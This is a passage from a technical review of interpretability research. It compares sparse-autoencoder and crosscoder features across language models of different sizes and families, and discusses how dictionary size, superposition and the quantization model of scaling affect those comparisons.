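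The Pythia and Gemma 2 comparisons each cover only one pair of model sizes, and they differ in dictionaries, training data and model family, so they don't test whether features recur more often between large models than between small ones.

### Two dictionaries for one model

A comparison between sizes also needs a baseline from two dictionaries trained on the same model. An SAE's weights start at random values, and different starting values lead to different features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that only about 30 percent of the 131,000 features in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B had a counterpart in a second dictionary that differed only in its random seed.

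In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured the share of features that two dictionaries trained on the same model have in common, for models of several sizes. Because both dictionaries describe the same model, their directions can be compared directly. The researchers paired the features one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its similarity with its partner was at least 0.7. For dictionaries trained on the Pile, the share was 58 percent in Llama 3.2 1B, 22 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and 11 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test with dictionaries trained on text generated by each model, it was 71 percent in Pythia 1.4B and 29 percent in Pythia 2.8B. Three other sets of training text gave a similar gap between the two Pythia models.

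The dictionaries for larger models may be less fully trained, so these results don't show that larger models have less definite features. Cho and colleagues used 100 million tokens for most dictionaries and 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models have longer vectors, so their dictionaries have more values to learn from about the same amount of text. Pythia 2.8B is also unusual in other ways, such as its small attention heads.

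These shares limit how much overlap a comparison between sizes can find. Suppose Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B had exactly the same features, and each dictionary found a random part of them. If two dictionaries for the 2.8B model share 29 percent of their features, a feature from the 1.4B model's dictionary would also have about a 29 percent chance of appearing in a dictionary for the 2.8B model. The match between sizes could then be no higher than about 29 percent, and a researcher without the same-model baseline might conclude that most features were new.

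Lan and colleagues compared one of their own dictionaries for Pythia 70M with EleutherAI's dictionary for the same model and kept about 4.6 percent of feature pairs, a much smaller share than they kept between EleutherAI's dictionaries for the 70M and 160M models. Differences in how the dictionaries were trained therefore mattered more than the difference between the models.

Wang and colleagues provide the best comparison with baselines, although they studied architecture rather than size. They compared Pythia 160M with Mamba 130M, a model of similar size that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Both were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. For each Pythia feature, they searched all layers of Mamba for the most correlated feature, using 1 million tokens. As baselines, they repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with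 a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia model.

| Compared with Pythia 160M | Average maximum correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries, same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia 160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba 130M | 0.74 |

The largest drop in the average, from 1 to 0.81, comes from training new dictionaries. Retraining the language model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison between Pythia 160M and 410M, which would show an effect of size only if its average fell below about 0.76.

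The average also hides large differences between features. Wang and colleagues found that feature pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly simple, each active on a single token, suffix or punctuation mark. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples, which lowers their correlation. Most features with very low correlations had no clear meaning. Two models could therefore have a high average because they share many simple features, even if their complex features differ.

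Matching features were usually at similar relative depths. Pythia 160M has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and a feature in layer l of Pythia most often had its match near layer 2l of Mamba. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues, who compared whole activations rather than individual features and found that Qwen 2.5 14B resembles a stretched version of the 1.5B model.

### Common features and dictionary size

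Two dictionaries of the same model might differ because the model has no fixed set of features, or because it has more features than either dictionary can hold, so each contains a different subset. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for the second explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

One uniqueness proof assumes that a model builds each representation from a fixed set of M directions and uses at most K of them for any one input. If the inputs are varied enough, this set is essentially unique. Any smaller set that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

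Real dictionaries are usually too small to hold every atom. Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … be the shares of inputs on which the atoms are active, from the most common to the rarest. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary of size m contains a close match for atom i whenever

p_i ≥ C · (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M)

where C is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the atoms that would be left out if the dictionary held only the m most common ones. Larger dictionaries leave out less, so they are guaranteed to include more atoms, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak, though. If p_i is proportional to 1/i², it covers only about the √m most common atoms, up to a constant factor. For a dictionary of 4,096 that is about 64. In their simulations, the dictionaries recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

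The theory predicts that common features should appear in every sufficiently large dictionary, while rare ones may vary. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. When they compared activations instead, 60 percent of features matched for one model and 66 percent for the other. As predicted, features that were active more often were more likely to persist.

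They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text. Any two of these dictionaries had between 26 and 59 percent of their directions in common. The principal components of the same collections mostly had no matches, and never more than 15 percent of them matched, so the dictionaries' overlap is not just a result of similar data.

These results fit with those of Cho and colleagues better than they appear to from the numbers. Cho and colleagues counted every feature equally, so many rare features can make the share of features with a partner low even if two dictionaries agree on all the common ones. The share also depends on which dictionary's features are counted. If 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 have a partner in a dictionary of 131,072, only about 2 percent of the larger dictionary's features have a partner in the smaller.

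The theory also suggests that the month features in the example above could come from feature splitting, where a small dictionary has one direction for a broad concept and a larger one has separate directions for its subtypes. Peng and colleagues found that some broad features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in larger ones. For example, a feature for words beginning with "a" was replaced by features for particular two-letter beginnings, then returned. This stopped happening when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per input as the largest ones. So when two features of a large model match the same feature of a small model, the cause may be the dictionaries' settings rather than the models' sizes.

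Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, not models of different sizes in one family, and embedding models may differ from models trained to predict text. But the theory suggests a better test for a family. A researcher could match features between two model sizes and plot the share that recur against how often they are active, then do the same for two dictionaries of one model. If the two model sizes had the same atoms, both shares should fall in a similar way as features become rarer. If a smaller share of common features recurred between model sizes than between the two dictionaries, that would be strong evidence of a real difference between the models.

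### Dictionaries trained on several models

Training one dictionary on several models avoids the matching step. In a crosscoder, each feature has a single activation for both models but a separate direction in each. If f_i is the activation of feature i on a token, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activation vectors as

x_A ≈ f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

x_B ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The directions u and v can have different numbers of components, so the method also works for models of different widths. Training minimises both reconstruction errors while keeping few features active. If a feature is useful for only one model, its direction in the other should shrink towards zero. Researchers classify features by the relative lengths of their two directions:

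r_i = ½ · [(‖u_i‖ − ‖v_i‖) / max(‖u_i‖, ‖v_i‖) + 1]

An r of 0.5 means that both directions are equally long, while values near 0 or 1 mean that the feature belongs almost entirely to one model. For example, lengths of 1 and 0.8 give an r of 0.6, so the feature counts as shared. Larger models often have longer activation vectors, so researchers have to rescale the vectors before comparing models of different sizes. If one model's vectors were ten times as long, a perfectly shared feature would have r = 0.95 and appear to belong to that model alone.

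Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, warn that crosscoders can overestimate how much two models share. They trained two five-layer models on the same 1 billion tokens. One was an ordinary model, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity close to zero.

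Low cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vectors is weak evidence against a shared feature when the models were trained separately. Their coordinates do not line up, so even identical features would normally have unrelated directions, and cosine similarity is not defined for models of different widths. It is more informative for a model and its fine-tuned version, which start from the same coordinates, and much of the earlier work with crosscoders compared such pairs. Equal decoder vector lengths alone do not show that a feature has the same role in both models. The crosscoder computes one activation from both models together, so it cannot show whether each model on its own would have activated the feature on the same tokens.

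To address the problem, Chaudhari and colleagues required some features to have the same direction in both models and penalised their activity less. The new crosscoder explained about 87 percent of the variance and classified 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as specific to the ordinary model and 910 as specific to the mixture-of-experts model. The features required to have the same direction had a cosine similarity of about 1 by design. Other shared features still had low cosine similarities, and some pointed in opposite directions. This method cannot be used directly on models of different widths, because such models cannot have a direction in common.

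A better test is to let each model select features on its own. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this with a shared dictionary trained on base models of about 1 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder, which computes feature activations, and its own decoder, which turns them back into an activation vector. The models' tokenizers differ, so the team divided the text into stretches that end at the same point for all four models.

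For each stretch, the method keeps 128 features active. In half of the training steps, all four models select these features together, after rescaling so that the model with the largest activations does not dominate. In the other half, one randomly chosen model selects them for all four. The method also trains each model's features to reconstruct the activations of the other three. This should give a feature the same meaning in every model.

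When each model selected its own features, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 percent for separate dictionaries. On average, all four models selected the same 59 of 128 features. The median correlation between the models' activations of a feature was 0.785, 1.8 times as high as for separately trained dictionaries matched afterwards. Comparing separate dictionaries may therefore substantially underestimate the similarity between models.

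Some of this agreement comes from training, because the method rewards features that work for every model. To address this, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for models that had not been used to train it. Hunyuan 1.8B, from a different developer, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B both did about as well with the frozen dictionary as with their own. For a model held out from the original four, the shared dictionary explained about 98 percent as much variance as the model's own. But the study did not test an untrained network, which a flexible encoder and decoder might also fit quite well.

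The four models come from different families and are about the same size, and none of the models added later provides a second size from the same family. Qwen3.5 2B comes closest, but it belongs to a later generation than the Qwen3 model and mostly uses a different kind of attention. Ognev and colleagues say they have not tested larger models. To apply the method to one family, a researcher could train a dictionary on Pythia 410M, freeze it, and fit encoders and decoders for the 70M and 6.9B models. If using the frozen dictionary instead of its own reduced accuracy much more for the 6.9B model than for a second 410M run, the 6.9B model would probably have features that the 410M model lacks.

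A feature can also be active in the same contexts in two models but affect their predictions differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature reflects the input and how well changing it steers the output. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores, much lower than the 0.785 for activations. Some features that responded to particular tokens in all four models had no effect on the output when used for steering.

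## How the mix of features changes with size

Some features recur across the sizes of a family, but larger models predict text better, so their features must also differ somehow. A larger model may have features that a smaller one lacks, or it may represent the same features more accurately. Toy models support both possibilities. In direct measurements from 2026, the mix of features changed with size, but some of this change could be because the dictionaries used were small for the larger models.

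### Three ways to be coarser

A small model can be a coarser version of a large one in three ways. It may lack some features, such as one for a rarely mentioned river. It may have one broad feature where the large model has several narrow ones, such as a single feature for words in capitals instead of separate features for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Or it may have the same features but store them with more overlap, because it has fewer dimensions.

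| Change in the larger model | Effect on feature matching | Effect on similarity scores |
|---|---|---|
| New features | Most of the small model's features have a partner, but many of the large model's do not | CKA stays high if the new features are rare |
| Splitting | Several of the large model's features have the same partner, with moderate correlations | mKNN is likely to fall more than CKA, because close neighbours change but the broad layout does not |
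| Less overlap | Features match one to one | Two wide models score higher than two narrow ones |

New features and splitting both mean the large model contains information the small one lacks. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that linear maps from large to small models lost less than maps from small to large.

If larger models differ from small ones only in having less overlap between features, a narrow model should resemble a wide model more than it resembles another narrow one, because the two narrow models' features overlap in different ways. In the earlier example of models that mix the same 1,000 features at random, two models of width 512 had a debiased CKA of 0.34. The same formula gives about 0.52 for one of them and a model of width 4,096. If small models instead differed only in lacking rare features, two runs of the small model would be the most alike. In the ITDA study,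 runs of GPT-2 small were more similar to each other than to runs of GPT-2 medium, which suggests that overlap is not the only difference. However, that study compared dictionaries and did not use CKA.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, describe a small model as holding the first part of a larger model's list of skills. They make three assumptions:

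1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given one or lacks it.
2. Models learn the most useful skills first, and larger models get further down the list.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law.

The k-th skill helps with a share of tokens equal to

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters learns about the first n = N/C. If each skill also lowers the loss equally on the tokens that need it, the remaining loss depends on the total frequency of the missing skills:

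L − L_∞ ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^−α ∝ N^−α

Here L_∞ is the loss of a model with every skill. A smooth fall in loss can therefore be the sum of many sudden improvements. Michaud and colleagues showed this by training small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle about bit strings, with some versions much more common than others. The networks learned each version abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly.

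The measured value of α for the first six Pythia sizes is 0.083. The 6.9B model was left out because it did not fit the trend. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has 1,000 skills and one with 1 billion has 10,000. With this α, the most common skill helps with 8 percent of tokens, the 1,000th most common with one token in 22,000, and the 10,000th with one in 270,000. The small model lacks 90 percent of the large model's skills, but those skills help with only about 9 percent of tokens.

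Similarity scores could easily miss such a difference. Suppose each skill has one feature, the features do not overlap, and each has a variance proportional to its frequency. The CKA between the two models is then

√[ (p₁² + … + p₁₀₀₀²) / (p₁² + … + p₁₀₀₀₀²) ] ≈ 0.9999

If every feature had the same variance instead, CKA would be only 0.32. A small model can therefore score high even if it lacks most of the large model's features. Feature matching would also miss most of the new skills, because each helps with one token in 100,000 on average and most would not appear in a sample of 30,000 tokens, the size Lan and colleagues used for Pythia.

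### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in a real model by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, meaning that similar changes to the parameters would affect the model's loss on them. Many groups were coherent, including one whose tokens continued a numbered sequence.

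The sizes of these groups should follow the same power law as the skills. On a log-log plot of size against rank, the slope was −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from α = 0.083. Michaud and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the measured slope, so the two values agree within the margin of error. But this is a weak test, because slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 would mean that ten times as many parameters remove anywhere from 9 to 64 percent of the avoidable loss.

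The value of α is also uncertain. The formula describes only the loss above L_∞, but 0.083 is the exponent for the whole loss. No model can predict text perfectly, so L_∞ is above zero and the exponent for the loss above it must be larger than 0.083. A larger α would bring the predicted slope closer to the measured one and change the numbers in the example above.

The model's assumption that skills are all-or-nothing is harder to defend, because the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on several skills but acknowledge that learning might be gradual. With one training run per size, even a sudden improvement on a token could be noise.

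Xia and colleagues' comparison of OPT models is better evidence that models learn skills in a common order. But the 1.3B model got worse at predicting some tokens, which cannot be explained if models only gain skills.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of adding parameters but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. It also points out that if the frequency of the kth most common skill were exactly proportional to 1/k, the quantization model would predict a scaling exponent of zero for size, which contradicts the improvement observed in larger models.

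### Less overlap as an alternative

Loss can also follow a power law when no features are missing. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress many features into m dimensions and reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training term that either shrinks the features' vectors or keeps them near length 1.

With weak superposition, the networks stored only the most common features, so the loss depended on the total frequency of the rest, as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, every feature had a vector, and the loss came from overlap between the vectors. This loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

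The reason is geometric. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, and ν is larger than m, the largest overlap (the absolute value of the inner product) between any two is at least

κ = √[ (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)) ]

For 50,000 features, the overlap κ is 0.044 at width 512 (Pythia 70M) and 0.015 at width 4,096 (Pythia 6.9B). The loss depends on κ², which is almost nine times smaller at the larger width.

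Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models have strong superposition and agree with this prediction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the fitted exponent for width as 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The review cautions that this match does not show interference between features causes the loss, and that the analysis treated tokens as features. Tokens are a poor test of whether small models lack features, because every model in a family has a vector for every token.

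The two accounts could also apply at different sizes. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (2026), a toy model represented more features as its width increased. Beyond a critical width, it represented all of them, and the loss fell in inverse proportion to width. The toy model does not show whether real language models are above or below the critical width, and the answer may differ between common and rare features.

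Pythia 12B has a width of 5,120, so it can hold at most 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, too few even for its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The claim by Upadhyay and colleagues that larger models "gradually give each feature its own direction" is therefore too strong if it means directions without overlap.

### Neurons in Pythia and OPT

The first evidence from real families came from studies of MLP neurons in 2023. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, using early versions that EleutherAI later replaced. They trained classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, from a limited number of neurons. If a classifier needs only one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the property.

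On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for each property, but this varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from single neurons as size increased. Results for parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest properties, such as capitalisation, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues explain these patterns with the quantization model and splitting. Under the quantization model, small models already have the common features, and larger ones gain rarer features such as facts. Under splitting, if a large model divides its feature for capitals into several narrower ones, a classifier for all capitals needs more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did not test the explanation for capitals directly. A larger model also has more neurons to choose from (about 524,000 in the 6.9B model and 12,000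 in the 70M), so its best single neuron may fit better even if the underlying features are the same.

Switching off one neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the 70M model but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9B model. The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons, so each French neuron may simply be a smaller part of a larger system.

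*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT models from 125M to 66B parameters. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so the inputs that activate them are easy to count. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70 percent of neurons never activated on a sample of over 20 million tokens. These silent neurons were all in the first half of the network and were less common in smaller models. They may be unused, or they may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample, in which case they might represent features that smaller models lack.

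Larger models also had more token detectors, which are neurons that respond to just a few tokens, usually forms of one word such as "school" and "Schools". The 66B model had 5,351 of them. The detectors in each layer mostly responded to different tokens from those in earlier layers, and together they covered more than 10,000 tokens. Token detectors may not make up a larger share of neurons in larger models, though. They are only about 0.2 percent of the 66B model's roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons.

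Some features disappeared as models got larger. Most OPT models below 6.7B had neurons that switched on and off at regular positions in the text, regardless of the words. Ten such neurons in one layer of the 125M model together covered every position. Larger models had no neurons of this type and encoded position less exactly. A small model's features are therefore not always a subset of a larger model's.

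Design can matter more than size here too. The 350M model had no silent neurons, which Voita and colleagues attribute to it applying normalisation after the attention and MLP steps instead of before them.

### Persistent features

Recent studies of how features change with size use SAEs instead of single neurons. A standard SAE treats each token separately, although a topic or a language may continue for many tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature carry part of its activity forward. If a_t is a feature's new activation at token t, the SAE reconstructs the model's activations from

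h_t = λ·h_(t−1) + (1 − λ)·a_t

A feature's persistence, λ, is the share of h that carries over to the next token. Training sets λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. A feature with λ = 0 depends only on the current token, while one with λ = 0.9 still has about half of its activity after seven tokens.

Luo and colleagues trained such SAEs on one layer of each of seven Pythia models. The median λ rose from 0.125 in the 160M model to 0.338 in the 12B model, and the 95th percentile rose from 0.445 to 0.622. The rank correlation between model size and median persistence was 0.893, and it rose to 0.927 when they added Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2.

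Differences in training are unlikely to explain an increase this large. Five ways of initialising λ for the 160M model gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. All the SAEs had 16,384 features and about 20 new activations per token, regardless of model size.

Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may use more features to keep track of long contexts, but they did not test this. On average, h reaches back λ/(1 − λ) tokens. This distance rises from 0.14 to 0.51 tokens for the median feature and from 0.8 to 1.6 for the 95th percentile, so most of the measured change concerns the previous token or two rather than long contexts. In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, however, the features that best tracked a text's subject were in the slowest 1 percent, which the median and 95th percentile don't describe.

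### Single-token features

Features for individual words appear to become rarer as models get larger. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts SAE features that respond mainly to one word and its variants, such as "climb" and "climbing". It reports a prevalence of 1.48 percent in GPT-2 small, 0.47 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14 percent in Gemma 2 9B. A power law fitted to these figures has an exponent of −0.51, so prevalence would fall to about a third with each tenfold increase in parameters.

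The fit uses only three models, and Cho, Wu and colleagues call it mainly descriptive. GPT-2 small also differs from Gemma 2 in tokenizer, training data and type of SAE, so the only comparison within a family is between the two Gemma models. The type of SAE can matter more than the model's size, since the prevalence for Gemma 2 9B was 46 times that for Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but has a different type of SAE.

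This decline is consistent with Voita and colleagues, because the number of token detectors can rise while their share falls. And because the dictionary is fixed at 16,384 features, it may include fewer single-token features for a large model even if the model has more of them, provided that other kinds of features have increased faster.

### When the dictionary is too small

A dictionary that is too small for a large model can make the mix of features seem to change when it has not. Suppose a small model has 6,000 lasting features with λ = 0.4 and 10,000 brief ones with λ = 0.1. A dictionary of 16,384 can hold them all, and the median λ is 0.1. A larger model has four times as many of each, so the mix is the same, but the same dictionary can hold only about a quarter of them. If lasting features are active on more tokens, including them reduces reconstruction error more, and the 24,000 lasting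 features can fill the whole dictionary. The median λ would then rise to 0.4, and the brief features, including those for single words, would be missing from the results.

Real dictionaries do not sort features this neatly, and they can also merge several narrow features into a broad one. But the example shows how one limitation could produce both 2026 results. The dictionary's 16,384 features are 21 times the number of dimensions in Pythia 160M but only 3.2 times the number in Pythia 12B.

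Cho, Wu and colleagues measured how dictionary size affects the prevalence of single-token features in GPT-2 small. Prevalence rose from 0.8 percent with 4 features per dimension to 1.48 percent with 32, roughly in proportion to dictionary size to the power 0.3. Their comparison of models used dictionaries with 32 features per dimension for GPT-2 small, 7.1 for Gemma 2 2B and 4.6 for Gemma 2 9B. If the same relationship held for Gemma 2, the smaller ratios alone would lower prevalence from 1.48 percent in GPT-2 small to 0.94 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.83 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The actual figures are 0.47 and 0.14 percent, so dictionary size probably explains some of the decline but not most of it.

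There is no such estimate for persistence, because Luo and colleagues did not vary the dictionary size. The limit of 20 new activations per token may also affect λ. A persistent SAE can use leftover activity from earlier tokens to improve its reconstruction, and this helps more when 20 new activations describe a token poorly. When Luo and colleagues allowed only the 20 strongest values of h for each token, the variance explained fell by 0.012 in Pythia 160M and by 0.036 in Gemma 2 2B. For standard SAEs, the same limit reduced it by only 0.002 and 0.012. λ might therefore be higher in larger models even if their features last no longer.

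An SAE for Pythia 12B would need about 109,000 features to match the ratio of features to dimensions in the 160M model's SAE. If the median persistence stayed near 0.34 with that many features and a larger allowance of new activations, the increase would probably reflect the model itself. If it fell towards 0.125, most of the increase would have come from the SAE's limits.
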